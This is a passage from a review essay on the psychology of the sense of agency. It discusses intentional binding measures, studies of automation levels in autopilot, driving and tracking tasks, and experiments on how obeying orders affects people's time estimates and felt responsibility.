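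Siebertz and Jansen (2022), in *Diverging implicit measurement of sense of agency*, gave the clock and interval tasks to the same people, expecting those with strong binding on one to have strong binding on the other. In two experiments, with 46 and 36 students, they found moderate evidence that the two measures were uncorrelated, even though each was reliable. *Influence of arousal on intentional binding* cites a meta-analysis by Tanaka and colleagues in which the clock task produced larger effects. If a clock study and an interval study produce different results, they may therefore have measured different things.

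### The brain's response to the tone

Interval estimates are still self-reports, so some researchers also record brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. They measure the N1, a dip in voltage roughly a tenth of a second after a sound, which participants can't easily adjust to make a good impression. The tone is physically the same in every condition, so a difference in the N1 suggests that the brain has processed the tone differently.

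It is less clear whether a larger or a smaller N1 indicates more agency. Sensations that people cause themselves usually feel weaker than the same sensations from outside, which is why it is hard to tickle yourself. One would therefore expect a smaller response when people feel more agency. Caspar and colleagues predicted a larger one, because an earlier study had found stronger responses to outcomes after free choices than after instructed ones. They suggested that their tones came too late for the usual weakening, which happens only briefly after a movement. This may be right, but then the same change in the N1 could indicate more agency in one study and less in another, so the N1 is better evidence that two conditions differ than of which one involves more agency.

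### Three explanations of the sense of agency

Researchers could use binding to measure the sense of agency without knowing what produces it, but they need some explanation of that to predict what happens when a machine or a superior picks the action.

The comparator model bases the sense of agency on how the brain controls movement. When a person presses a key, the brain sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of that command to predict what the movement will feel like and what will follow. It compares this prediction with what the senses register. According to the model, the person feels a sense of agency only when the two match.

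Some of the evidence comes from a tickling experiment described in *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012), in which people moved one hand and a robot passed the movement on as a touch to the other palm. The touch felt more ticklish as the delay between movement and touch grew, presumably because it matched the brain's prediction less well. Moore and Obhi review another experiment, in which a magnetic pulse sometimes moved people's finger while they were preparing to press a key with it. Binding was weaker even though the finger made the intended movement, so wanting a movement and then seeing it happen was apparently not enough for normal binding. Haggard (2005), in *Conscious intention and motor cognition*, concluded that agency results from the brain's predictive control of movement and is more than an inference after the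 fact.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner thought that the sense of agency was an inference. In his theory of apparent mental causation, people have no conscious access to the processes that produce their actions, so they work out whether they caused an action from what they can observe. They feel that they caused it if they thought of it just beforehand, the thought fits the action, and nothing else is a plausible cause.

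Berberian and colleagues describe two demonstrations. In one, participants watched themselves in a mirror while a person hidden behind them reached forward, so that the hidden person's hands appeared in place of their own. Participants felt more control over the hands if they heard an instruction before each movement, but not if they heard it afterwards. In the other, people typed random letters for five minutes without seeing the screen, then rated how far they had authored various words. They had typed none of these words, but they gave higher ratings to "deer", which they had seen earlier in a supposedly unrelated task.

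Both demonstrations relied on people's own reports, but beliefs about who is responsible can also change binding, an indirect measure of the sense of agency. Moore and Obhi describe a study by Desantis and others in which the participant's keypress always caused a tone, but a cue beforehand suggested that either the participant or a partner would cause it. Binding was stronger when participants believed that they would cause the tone. Wegner's theory and the comparator model therefore don't divide cleanly, with the first explaining the judgement of agency and the second explaining the feeling.

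Moore and others proposed that the brain combines several cues, including motor predictions, results and beliefs, and gives more weight to the reliable ones. They drew on an experiment in which a keypress produced a tone either 75 or 50 percent of the time. At 75 percent, people judged the keypress to have happened later, closer to the expected tone, even on trials when no tone came. At 50 percent, their judgments shifted only if the tone sounded. Prediction seems to have been enough to cause the shift at 75 percent, while at 50 percent the tone must have changed the perceived time of a keypress already made.

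*Cue integration and the perception of action in intentional binding* (Wolpe, Haggard and colleagues, 2013) discusses a precise version of this idea for the perceived time of each event. The standard formula for combining two cues weights each in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is its standard deviation. Suppose a person's hearing places a tone 250 milliseconds after the keypress, with a standard deviation of 50, while the keypress leads them to expect it at 150, with a standard deviation of 100. The weights are then 0.8 and 0.2, and the person perceives the tone at 0.8 × 250 + 0.2 × 150 = 230 milliseconds, which is 20 milliseconds too early.

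Researchers can't do the same calculation for agency itself, because a belief such as "my manager chose this" has no standard deviation in milliseconds. Without a separate measure of each cue's reliability, they can explain nearly any result afterwards by adjusting the weights.

### When a machine or another person selects the action

The three accounts differ most when somebody else does the choosing and the participant still does the pressing.

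| Account | Machine selects and carries out the action | Machine or person selects, participant presses the key |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing predicted with actual results | Little or no agency, as there is no motor command to predict from | No change, if the participant knows what the key will do |
| Inferring authorship from prior thought | Weak agency, as the machine is an obvious rival cause | Could go either way |
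| Weighing several cues | Depends on beliefs and on what the participant can see | A partial reduction, as the motor cue remains but other cues point elsewhere |

Wegner's theory does not clearly predict whether orders strengthen or weaken the sense of agency. An order puts the thought of the action into a person's head just before they act, as the instructions did in the mirror experiment, and this should strengthen the sense of agency. But the order is also another plausible cause of the action, which should weaken it. The same ambiguity applies to an AI's draft. Officials who read the letter before approving it have a clear prior thought of the outcome, but they also know that the thought came from the AI.

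Experiments with pairs of people test the comparator model's prediction fairly directly. In one that Moore and Obhi describe, a follower had to press a key as fast as possible once a leader had pressed. Followers denied responsibility for the tone but showed as much binding as leaders. The model predicts this binding because followers issued their own motor commands and knew that a tone was coming.

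A related experiment is much harder for the model to explain. Two people rested their fingers on the same bar, and when one pressed it, the other let their finger move down with it. The passive partner reported no agency, and the force sensor detected no push from them, yet they showed the same binding. Moore and Obhi suggest that acting together may be a special case in which a person's own motor commands matter less. If so, the model's predictions about people working with machines depend on whether they experience the machine as a partner, which the model gives no way to determine.

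Caspar and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Barlas and Obhi in which people had a weaker sense of agency when they had fewer actions to choose from. A comparator that only checks predictions against results does not explain this if every key is equally predictable. The weighing of cues explains it more easily, if having had a choice is one of the cues. An order in effect leaves one option, an official with a draft and two buttons has two, and an official writing the letter unaided has many more. If the number of options matters in the same way outside the laboratory, people should feel less agency when approving a draft than when writing one, but more than when obeying an order to send it.

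## Automation and the feeling of control, from 2012

In an early test of part of this prediction, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had people use a simulated autopilot to avoid a collision at four levels of automation. At one level, the machine worked out and set up the manoeuvre, and the person only pressed a button to carry it out. Most later studies also found that people feel less agency when a machine does more of the work, but in several, a machine's help made people feel more in control.

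### Four levels of autopilot

Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA took part, none with particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. They watched their aircraft follow a planned path on a screen until another aircraft, circled in red, appeared on the path. Avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. The machine detected the conflict at every level of automation, and took over one more of these steps at each higher level.

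| Level | Who chooses the heading | Who sets it | Who engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Machine | Person | Person |
| 3 | Machine | Machine | Person |
| 4 | Machine | Machine | Machine |

A green light and a short sound marked engagement. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict, and participants estimated the delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. They completed nine trials at each level, three for each delay, with the levels in random order. After each set, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3.

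With each step that the machine took over, the interval estimates grew longer and the causal ratings fell. Partial eta squared was 0.69 for the estimates and 0.79 for the ratings. This statistic is the variation explained by automation divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. Both values are very large by the usual standards, but each participant experienced all four levels of automation, so the calculation excludes stable differences between people. The values would probably have been smaller in a comparison of separate groups.

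The two measures also correlated within each person, at −0.84 on average. Berberian and colleagues took this as support for using interval estimates to measure agency. But each person's correlation rests on only four points, one for each level of automation. Any two measures that change steadily across those levels would correlate strongly, even if they had nothing else in common.

The ratings are also an imperfect measure. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) warn in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that people who notice several experimental conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if their sense of agency is the same in all of them. Participants in the autopilot experiment almost certainly noticed that the machine was doing more.

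At the 750-millisecond delay, automation had no significant effect on the estimates. Berberian and colleagues suggest that people connect an action with its effect only within a certain window of time, which depends on the task, and that 750 milliseconds was too soon for this one. Automation's effect may also have been too small to detect at that delay. If automation lengthened every estimate by a tenth, it would add 225 milliseconds at the longest delay but only 75 at the shortest. Each person completed only three trials for each combination of automation level and delay, so random variation could easily mask a change of 75 milliseconds.

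### Pressing only "engage"

The third level is the closest early analogue of approval. The machine had already selected and set the heading, but nothing happened until the participant pressed "engage". The keypress, the signal light, the final message and the interval to be judged were the same as when participants did everything themselves. Yet participants judged the interval to be longer and felt that they had done less to cause the manoeuvre. A comparator that checks only whether the keypress had its expected result would not predict this. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing, planning and carrying out an action all contribute to the sense of agency.

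The second level supports this conclusion more directly. Participants still turned the scroll wheel and pressed the button, and lost only the choice of heading, but their estimates were already longer than under full control. So doing less with their hands doesn't fully explain the third level's result.

It is harder to tell how much agency the final press preserved. At full automation there was no keypress, so participants judged the interval between the signal light and the sound. The longer estimates at that level could reflect the different starting event rather than a loss of agency. The causal ratings don't have this problem, and they also fell from the third level to the fourth, which suggests that people gave themselves some credit for pressing "engage".

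The press differed from the benefits official's approval. Berberian and colleagues describe no button for rejecting the machine's heading, and participants had no file to check it against, so they were completing the machine's plan more than authorising it. An official who reads the case and seriously considers rejecting the draft makes a choice that these participants did not, and so might lose less of the sense of agency. But participants saw the result within about two seconds, and the official may never see it.

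The sample is also a limit. It had only thirteen people, and pilots who supervise autopilots for a living might respond differently, either because they have learned to see the whole system as under their command or because they stopped feeling involved long ago.

### The point at which help starts to cost agency

The autopilot took over whole steps, whereas Coyle, Moore and colleagues varied how strongly a computer helped with a single movement in *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, also published in 2012. Twenty-four people used a mouse to hit a target on the left or right, whichever they liked. Software pulled the pointer towards the nearest target, as if by gravity. Hitting a target caused a beep after 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds, and participants estimated the delay.

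The researchers set the strength of the pull to 0, 3, 6 or 9. At 3 and 6 the computer helped only while the participant was moving the mouse. At 9 the pointer went quickly to a target once it had left the starting area, even if the participant's hand stopped. Participants completed 36 trials at each strength.

With no help and with mild help, the average estimation errors were almost identical, at −17 and −16 milliseconds. With medium help the error rose to +10, and with the strongest help it was +5. The only significant difference between neighbouring levels was between mild and medium help. Coyle and colleagues had expected the sense of agency to decline gradually, but instead suggested that there may be a tipping point, up to which a computer can help without reducing it. Participants' comments indicated that they had noticed even the mild help, so simply knowing about the help did not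 seem to reduce their sense of agency.

I would not put much weight on the exact location of this tipping point, because the overall test only just reached significance, at p = 0.05. The more robust result is that choosing the goal does not guarantee a normal sense of agency. Participants chose the target at every level of automation, but still seem to have felt less agency once the computer controlled enough of the movement.

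In another experiment in the same paper, eighteen people caused a beep either by pressing a button or by tapping their own forearm. Total binding was 43 milliseconds for the button and 109 for the forearm, although the choice and the result were the same, so the measure depends considerably on the physical action. If a study finds that a new interface raises or lowers the sense of agency, the reason may therefore be a change in how people give commands rather than in how much they decide.

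How busy people are may also affect their feeling of control, at least when they share a task with a machine. In an online experiment reported in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021) assigned 180 people to three conditions. Some pressed a key whenever they wanted to cause a tone, others pressed it after an alert from the computer, and for the rest the computer triggered the tone itself. Participants then reproduced the delay before the tone by pressing the spacebar twice. Throughout, they had to remember two or eight letters.

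When reproducing the interval, people who acted freely made it 29 milliseconds too short on average, those who had received an alert made it 31 too long, and those who only watched made it 84 too long. The memory task made a difference only after an alert, when the average error was 2 milliseconds with two letters to remember and 61 with eight. Zanatto and colleagues suggest that remembering the letters took mental resources away from the keypress. In their other experiment that year, *Human-machine sense of agency*, which used shorter delays, binding was strongest with little automation and a light memory load.

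If the same is true of approval, an official might feel less agency over the two-hundredth draft of a busy day than over a single draft on a quiet one. But the alert was only a signal to press a key, with no proposal for people to evaluate. The researchers also advise designers to give instructions about two seconds before a person has to act. This doesn't follow from their results, because they varied the delay between the keypress and the tone, not between the alert and the keypress.

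In *Swarm UIs*, Jobert, Korghlou and colleagues (2026) studied interfaces made of many small moving modules, which can do part of a user's task themselves. In three experiments with nine levels of assistance, more assistance again meant a weaker sense of agency, regardless of the task's difficulty. Berberian is one of the researchers, so this is not a fully independent confirmation of the autopilot result, but the task was very different.

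### Driving, and assistance that raises the sense of agency

Intentional binding is hard to measure in drivers, even though driving seems a natural setting for studying these effects because many cars already share the steering with the driver. Wen and colleagues explain that the measure requires a gap between an action and its effect, and a car that responded late to the steering wheel would be hard to drive. Researchers have mostly had to ask drivers how much control they felt, or draw conclusions from their driving.

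In a simulator study that Wen and colleagues describe, the system corrected the steering only when the car was leaving the road. Drivers still reported a weaker sense of agency than when they drove unaided, probably because they could easily tell when the system had intervened. Other research found that people braked more slowly in an emergency when they had been using cruise control. This matters for safety, but it is poor evidence about agency, because the drivers may have been slow only because they did not have a foot ready.

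In other experiments, assistance increased people's feeling of control. Wen and others had people use the left and right keys to steer a dot into a square. The dot responded late and was hard to control. In one condition, the computer ignored every command that would have moved the dot away from the square. People rated their control as higher in this condition than when the computer carried out all of their commands. Another research group got the same result even after telling participants about the help.

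Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, looked for the level of automation at which such a benefit ends. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. The computer reduced their tracking error by a set percentage, so at 33 percent automation a cursor that would have been 30 pixels off was 20 pixels off. At full automation the cursor followed the target perfectly and the joystick did nothing, though participants had to keep moving it or the cursor would vanish. Nobody told them about the automation.

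People rated their control over a cursor as higher with 33 percent automation than with none. The ratings then levelled off and began to decline only when automation exceeded 90 percent. At full automation, they were lower than with no automation. Ueda and colleagues conclude that a small contribution to continuous control may be enough to maintain a sense of agency.

### Why the results differ

Good performance explains part of the difference. In the dot game and the tracking task, people were trying to do something difficult, and the machine made them better at it. When the computer in the tracking task instead increased errors by 66 percent, ratings of control fell. But performance can't be the whole explanation, because at full automation people rated their performance as better than ever while their ratings of control dropped. And if help raises the sense of agency by preventing failure,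 automation in the swarm experiments should have reduced that sense less when the task was hard, but it didn't.

Continuous control also seems to matter. Someone moving a joystick sees the cursor respond repeatedly and can come to believe that the whole movement is theirs, while someone who presses "engage" has only one action on which to base that belief. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, propose that the sense of agency depends on how much control remains with the person rather than on the level of automation. If this means actual control, it conflicts with the tracking results, where people had less control at 66 percent automation than with none but felt no less in control. The proposal fits those results better if it means how much control people think they have left.

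A third difference is who decides what to do and how to do it. Wen and colleagues describe a study of people operating a construction machine remotely. When the system blended the operator's own path with an ideal one, the work improved and the operator's sense of agency stayed about as high as under manual control. When the system instead moved the machine towards the goal, the sense of agency became much weaker. The operators wanted the machine to reach the goal in both cases, so the loss seems to have come from not seeing their own movements reflected in its path.

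Didion and colleagues tested people who choose an outcome and leave the rest to a computer, which is nearly the reverse of approval. In their second experiment, with 47 people in the final analysis, participants tried to collect points by moving a ghost left or right. They either pressed an arrow key to choose the direction or pressed the spacebar to let the computer choose at random. The computer then spoke the direction aloud, and the ghost moved.

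Whether or not they had chosen the direction, participants judged the interval between keypress and voice to be relatively short and the one between voice and movement to be longer. But when asked whether they had caused the movement, they mostly said yes if they had chosen the direction and no if they hadn't. The researchers conclude that people had no immediate feeling of agency over the final outcome, even when they judged that they had caused it.

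That conclusion is too strong. The analysis used the errors left over after a correction for interval length, and these average about zero across the two intervals, so if one is below zero, the other will tend to be above it. The raw errors showed a similar pattern, but zero has no special meaning for those either. The two intervals also began differently, one with the participant's own keypress and the other with a computer's voice. The experiment shows that people's judgement of agency can depend on whether they specified the outcome, while their time estimates do not change. An official who approves a draft authorises a specific outcome without having specified it, and the experiment had no condition like that.

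Another reason to be careful about the disagreement between these studies is that the clearest gains came from ratings in continuous tasks, while the losses appeared in both ratings and time estimates. People who have just done well at a game may rate their control partly by their score.

My best guess is that assistance preserves or raises the sense of agency when the machine helps people succeed at something they are already trying to do, so that they can still see their own actions in the result. Approving a draft doesn't fit this well. The official may share the agency's purpose, but usually hasn't started a decision for the system to improve. If the official reached a view on the case and then used the system to write it up, the comparison with the joystick would be much closer.

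### Showing people what the machine will do

If people feel less in control partly because they don't know what a machine is doing, telling them should help. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues tested this in two experiments on supervising an aircraft (*Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, 2018). Messages told participants what the system would do next. Participants accepted the system more readily, performed better and, according to Pagliari and colleagues, felt more in control.

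So the benefit went beyond acceptance, but it's less clear that the stronger sense of control produced the better performance. A message about what will happen next is useful to anyone supervising an aircraft, and could improve their performance and their sense of control independently.

In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), Vantrepotte and colleagues asked participants to avoid an obstacle, with or without a free choice of direction. In some conditions, participants also saw how confident the system was about which direction to take. When they saw this, they had a stronger sense of agency, were more confident in the decision, performed better and viewed the system more favourably.

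Taking away the choice of direction also went with a stronger sense of agency and better performance, whereas in the autopilot result, losing the choice of heading was enough to weaken the sense of agency. The researchers attribute the benefit to a lighter mental load. Pagliari and colleagues offer a possible mechanism, citing experiments in which people felt more control when a hidden cue had made their response easier to select. Perhaps a choice adds to the sense of agency when people have some basis for making it, but otherwise mostly adds effort. This could also apply to approval, since an official given a clear draft might feel more in charge of a bewildering case than if they had handled it alone.

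Explaining the reasons for an action might help further. In the conference poster *Sense of Agency in Human*, Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues (2023) simulated a ride in an autonomous car. An indirect measure of agency was highest when the car explained both its immediate and its more distant intentions, for instance that it was about to change lanes and planned to take the next exit.

A machine's appearance can also affect the sense of agency. Sahaï et al. (2022) found that people's sense of agency, measured with time estimates, was much weaker when they worked with a simple motor than with another person, but stronger with a humanoid robot than with the motor. Human-like features might thus restore some of the feeling without giving anyone more control. Pagliari and colleagues acknowledge that creating illusions of control is an ethical problem, but think it has to be weighed against the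 benefit of keeping operators engaged. The danger for the approving official is that a friendlier screen could make the decisions feel more like the official's own, even though the official checks them no more carefully than before.

### From feeling to behaviour

Few of these studies tested whether a change in the sense of agency alters what people do next. Chen and Zhang (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, using ratings of agency in three experiments. At higher levels of automation, people reported less agency and took fewer risks. When the analysis controlled for the agency ratings, the level of automation was no longer related to risk-taking. When the automation was more reliable, people reported more agency and took more risks, but the ratings explained only part of the relationship between reliability and risk-taking.

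This is the opposite of Caspar and colleagues' suggestion that workers who feel less agency might take greater risks. It also complicates the worry about refusal, because if a weaker sense of agency makes people cautious, its effect on an official depends on which button seems risky. Approving could wrongly end somebody's income, while rejecting could mean more work and an awkward question from a manager.

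The experiments varied the automation and measured both agency and risk-taking, so less trust in the machine, or a poorer understanding of it, could have reduced both. A better test would also need a measure of agency that predicts behaviour. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, cites doubts about whether the indirect measures predict behaviour, and uses a six-item questionnaire instead.

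## Acting under orders, from 2016

In 2016 Caspar and colleagues published two experiments that tested whether an order, which takes away only the choice of what to do, changes people's time estimates. The shocks in these experiments were real, unlike Milgram's, and everyone who gave them also received them.

Several later studies found the same change under orders, though its size varied and some groups showed no change on average. It is less clear that obedience causes the change, since having no choice might be enough to produce it.

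### Pairs who could take money or give shocks

Sixty female students took part in the first experiment, in pairs who didn't know each other. They sat face to face with a keyboard between them. One was the "agent" and the other the "victim", and they swapped roles halfway through. One key harmed the victim and earned the agent five pence, while the other key did neither. In most pairs the harm was the loss of five pence. In the rest it was a painful electric shock that made the victim's hand twitch visibly. A tone followed either key, and the agent estimated the delay. Each agent completed 60 trials in each of four conditions:

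- free choice, in which she picked the key and the experimenter looked elsewhere
- ordered, in which the experimenter stood beside her, watched her and told her on every trial whether to do the harm
- an active control, in which she pressed the space bar whenever she liked and only a tone followed
- a passive control, in which the experimenter pushed her finger down on the space bar

When free to choose, agents did harm on slightly more than half of the trials. Among agents who had started as victims, those who had received more shocks gave more, so participants evidently cared about what the keys did.

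The second experiment, with 22 women in Brussels, used only shocks. The researchers also recorded brain activity and asked participants afterwards to rate how responsible they had felt in each condition, from 0 to 100 percent.

| Measure | Free choice | Ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Interval estimate, first experiment | 370 ms | 437 ms |
| Interval estimate, second experiment | 366 ms | 424.5 ms |
| Responsibility rating, second experiment | 86.85% | 34.80% |
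| Size of the N1 response to the tone, second experiment | 10.70 µV | 8.15 µV |

Under orders, participants judged the interval to be 67 milliseconds longer in the first experiment and 58.5 milliseconds longer in the second. They made the same kind of movement in both conditions and knew equally well that a tone would follow, so the comparator model does not predict this difference.

Caspar and colleagues suggest that people who obey orders may experience their actions as closer to passive movements. Their evidence is that estimates in the ordered condition did not differ significantly from those in the passive one. But only 20 people were left in the second analysis, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that there was none. The same 20 people did distinguish between the two conditions when they rated their responsibility, giving 34.80 percent when they obeyed and 17.92 percent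 when somebody pushed their finger down.

The responsibility ratings also depended on more than whether participants had a choice. In the active control condition of the second experiment, participants chose between two keys without orders, but rated their responsibility at only 56.15 percent. This was lower than in the free-choice condition, presumably because nothing depended on which key they pressed.

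The N1 was smaller under orders than in free choice or even in the passive condition. If a smaller N1 means less agency, people felt less agency when they pressed a key on command than when somebody else moved their finger, which is hard to believe. The ordered condition was also the only one in which the experimenter spoke before each press, and listening to speech may have affected how the brain processed the next sound.

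### The same change when the order was to do no harm

On many ordered trials, the experimenter told the agent not to take the money or not to give the shock. Participants' estimates were longer under orders on these trials too. The effect of orders did not depend significantly on whether the agent did harm in either experiment (p = 0.099 in the first, above 0.5 in the second). The result also held after the researchers adjusted for the number of harmful actions each person had chosen and been ordered to do.

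This rules out some simple explanations. Watching a hand twitch might distort a person's sense of time, but there was no twitch on trials without a shock. People who have hurt somebody may want to distance themselves from it, but participants who left the other person's money alone had no harm to distance themselves from.

The experiments are limited in what they can show about atrocities. Caspar and colleagues present their results as relevant to the plea of "only obeying orders", which they suggest may reflect a real difference in experience. That may be so, but the difference they measured was just as present when the order was harmless. It seems to be a general effect of being told what to do, rather than a way of coping with having done wrong. This fits Milgram's theory, in which the agentic state covers everything an authority asks for, but it also fits the much less dramatic idea that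 people feel less agency whenever they haven't chosen what to do.

If approving a draft has a similar effect, the benefits official should feel less agency over drafts that continue payments as well as those that end them.

### A replication without an experimenter in the room

In both experiments the free-choice block always came before the ordered one, so that participants wouldn't imitate the orders when choosing freely. But participants might then have given longer estimates under orders because they were tired or resented losing the freedom they had just had. The experimenter, who stood beside them, might also have influenced them without meaning to.

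Akyüz and colleagues addressed these problems in their 2024 replication of the money version, which they ran online in the Netherlands during the pandemic. Participants joined a video meeting, in which the experimenter explained the game and then left. Each could take small sums from another participant, who was fake, and nobody took a turn as the victim. On free trials, the screen showed the Dutch word for "choose". On ordered trials, it showed the word for "forced", and a recorded voice told them whether to take the money. Some participants started with the free block and others with the ordered one.

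The 42 people in the analysis gave average estimates of 348 milliseconds when free to choose and 370 under orders. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002) and did not depend on which block came first or on whether participants took the money. So the 2016 result probably did not come from the fixed order of the experiments or from former victims' desire to retaliate.

But the difference of 21 milliseconds is only about a third of those in 2016. A narrower use of the scale doesn't explain this, because the standard deviation of individual averages was roughly 120 to 130 milliseconds both here and in the second 2016 experiment. Akyüz and colleagues mention that participants at home may have given noisier answers, but random noise alone would make the average difference less certain, not smaller. The absence of an experimenter, of a real victim or of real pain could each have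 reduced the difference, and the study changed all three at once.

The researchers also didn't ask participants whether they believed the other person was real. On free trials, participants took the money only a quarter of the time, and 11 of the 42 never took it. They may have been kind, or they may have doubted that the other person was real and wanted to look kind. Widespread disbelief would weaken the study as evidence about harming people on command. It would weaken the finding about choice less, because even a sceptic was free to choose the key on some trials and not on others.

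Participants also rated how free they had felt on a scale from 1 to 9, averaging 6.0 for free trials and 2.5 for ordered ones. People who had started with the ordered block felt less free even when they could choose, averaging 4.85 against 7.04 for the others. The earlier orders seem to have affected how people later judged their freedom, but their time estimates, the indirect measure, showed no such after-effect.

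### People whose sense of agency survived orders

In their 2021 brain-imaging study, Caspar and colleagues asked why orders affect some people more than others. In each pair, one person gave shocks from inside a scanner while watching the other's hand on live video. They then swapped roles, and the second person did the task outside the scanner. A recorded voice, edited to sound like an intercom, said "Give a shock", "Don't give a shock" or "You can decide". The screen showed which button did what only afterwards, so participants couldn't prepare the finger movement while deciding.

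The 25 people outside the scanner gave slightly longer time estimates under orders, while the 25 inside showed no difference on average. But the responsibility ratings of those inside fell by almost two-thirds. If the researchers had collected only one of these measures from the group inside, they would have reported either a large effect of orders or none, depending on the measure.

The table shows the results of these studies. The 2021 study reported how far people underestimated the delay, so its figures here are the average true delay (500 milliseconds) minus the average underestimate.

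| Study | Source of the orders | Free | Ordered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar and colleagues, 2016, first experiment | Experimenter beside the participant | 370 ms | 437 ms | 67 ms |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2016, second experiment | Experimenter beside the participant | 366 ms | 424.5 ms | 58.5 ms |
| Akyüz and colleagues, 2024 | Recording, online | 348 ms | 370 ms | 21 ms |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2021, outside the scanner | Recording | 308 ms | 324 ms | 16 ms |
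| Caspar and colleagues, 2021, inside the scanner | Recording | 427 ms | 426 ms | −1 ms |

The differences were largest when an experimenter stood next to the participant. Caspar and colleagues compare the scanner result to Milgram's condition in which the experimenter gave orders by telephone and far fewer people obeyed. Perhaps an order from a person in the room carries more authority than a recording. But a person in the room can also influence participants unintentionally, and the studies differed in so many other ways that the pattern is only suggestive.

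Within the scanner group, estimates changed under orders for some people but not others. People whose binding fell less under orders had relatively more activity under orders in part of the medial frontal gyrus, a region near the front of the brain that other studies have linked to choosing and holding back actions. So did people whose responsibility ratings fell less. Caspar and colleagues suggest that these people kept exerting their own will while they obeyed.

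That idea rests on correlations among 25 people. The researchers inferred the exertion of will from brain activity alone, and the same region is active when people resolve a conflict between two plans, which needn't involve any wish for independence. A small difference between conditions is also ambiguous, because someone who showed one may have felt a lot of agency even under orders, or little even when free to choose.

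### Soldiers and officer cadets

People who take orders for a living might respond differently. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, published in 2020, reports two studies of Belgian men who gave each other shocks for money, either freely or on command. The first compared civilian students with cadets who had just started officer training. The students gave longer estimates under orders, but the cadets' estimates did not reliably differ between conditions. The second study compared new cadets with senior cadets and privates, who had both served about five years on average. Only the senior cadets gave longer estimates under orders.

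The researchers concluded that military life weakens the sense of agency even when people are free to choose, and that training officers to be accountable can restore it. They based this partly on the longer estimates that new cadets gave, compared with civilians, in the free-choice condition.

But these scores were relative to each person's own average, so someone who gave the same estimates in both conditions would tend to score near zero in both. Compared with the civilians, that person would seem to have less agency when free and more under orders, whatever they actually felt. The scores are therefore good evidence that orders made less difference to the new cadets, but poor evidence that the cadets felt little agency when free.

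The timing also raises doubts about the researchers' explanation. They tested the new cadets in the first study at the start of training, so that members of a pair wouldn't know each other well. A few weeks of military life may have changed how the cadets experienced their actions, but it seems at least as likely that they were different when they arrived. The researchers found no convincing evidence of this in personality questionnaires, but there may have been differences that the questionnaires didn't measure.

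The brain responses and the time estimates support different conclusions about whether orders affect new or senior cadets. The new cadets' N1 was smaller under orders, like the civilians', although their time estimates hardly changed. The senior cadets' time estimates did change, but their N1 was large in both conditions.

*Neural correlates of the sense of agency* (2025) reports a later scanner study, which compared 19 officer cadets with 24 civilians, according to AlphaGalileo's *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?* This time participants showed less binding under orders than when free to choose, so being in a scanner doesn't always abolish the effect. The researchers found no differences in brain activity between cadets and civilians after correcting for the number of comparisons, and concluded that people's daily environment has minimal influence on the brain processes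 involved. With so few people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. But the result makes the idea that military life reshapes the sense of agency look less secure than it did in 2020.

### Obedience or lack of choice?

A participant under orders has one acceptable button instead of two, someone else has chosen it, and that person is in charge. Only the last difference involves authority. Caspar and colleagues suggested in 2016 that having fewer options might explain their result.

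Barlas and Obhi (2013), in *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, had already varied the number of options in an experiment with no harm and no trial-by-trial orders. Twenty-four students watched a clock like the one in the 2002 experiment and pressed a key. Every key produced the same tone 200 milliseconds later. In some blocks they had to press one particular key, while in others they could choose among three or seven. Total binding, calculated from the average errors, was about 12 milliseconds with one key, 30 with three and 67 with seven.

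So limiting people's options may be enough to weaken binding. But only the difference between one key and seven was significant, and only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Much of the increase with seven keys also came from the baseline, in which no tone followed the keypress. In that condition, people placed their keypress 58 milliseconds too early with seven keys, compared with 36 with one and 19 with three. When a tone followed, they placed it 11 to 13 milliseconds too early regardless of the number of keys. Subtracting the baselines therefore makes the tone appear to attract the keypress more strongly with seven keys.

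Antusch, Custers and colleagues (2021), in *Intentional action and limitation of personal autonomy*, found no evidence that control affected binding. They ran three experiments with a clock, giving people no, partial or full control over which key to press and when, and binding was moderate to strong throughout. According to a summary of the related doctoral thesis, *On how we experience ourselves as intentional agents* (2021), the restrictions clearly affected what people reported about their experience.

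The number of options is therefore a weak explanation for the 2016 results, especially as participants had only two keys even when they chose freely. A better explanation may be that somebody else selects the action. *Sense of Agency in Individual and Joint Actions* (Barlas, 2022) describes two experiments in which people pressed a left or right key, either as they liked or as a person or a small humanoid robot told them to. Binding was stronger and ratings of control were higher when people chose for themselves. It made no difference whether the instruction came from the person or the robot, or whether participants had been told that the robot made its own decisions or followed a program.

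A pre-programmed robot that says "left" has little authority of its own, so this suggests that authority is not needed. But participants followed the robot because a human experimenter had asked them to, and some of the experimenter's authority may have passed to the robot.

Other evidence also suggests that authority is not the main cause. In the first comparison of the military study, half of the participants took orders from a senior captain in uniform and half from a scientist in civilian clothes. This made no difference, even for the cadets, on whom a captain would be expected to have more effect than a scientist if authority were the main cause. In 2018 Caspar and colleagues found a reduced sense of agency when the orders came from a fellow volunteer playing the commander. The volunteers who gave the orders also had a reduced sense of agency.

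The military researchers argue that lack of choice isn't the explanation, because every group had the same options but only some gave longer estimates under orders. This shows that the number of options can't be the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that authority explains the rest, because people may also differ in how much they care about choosing.

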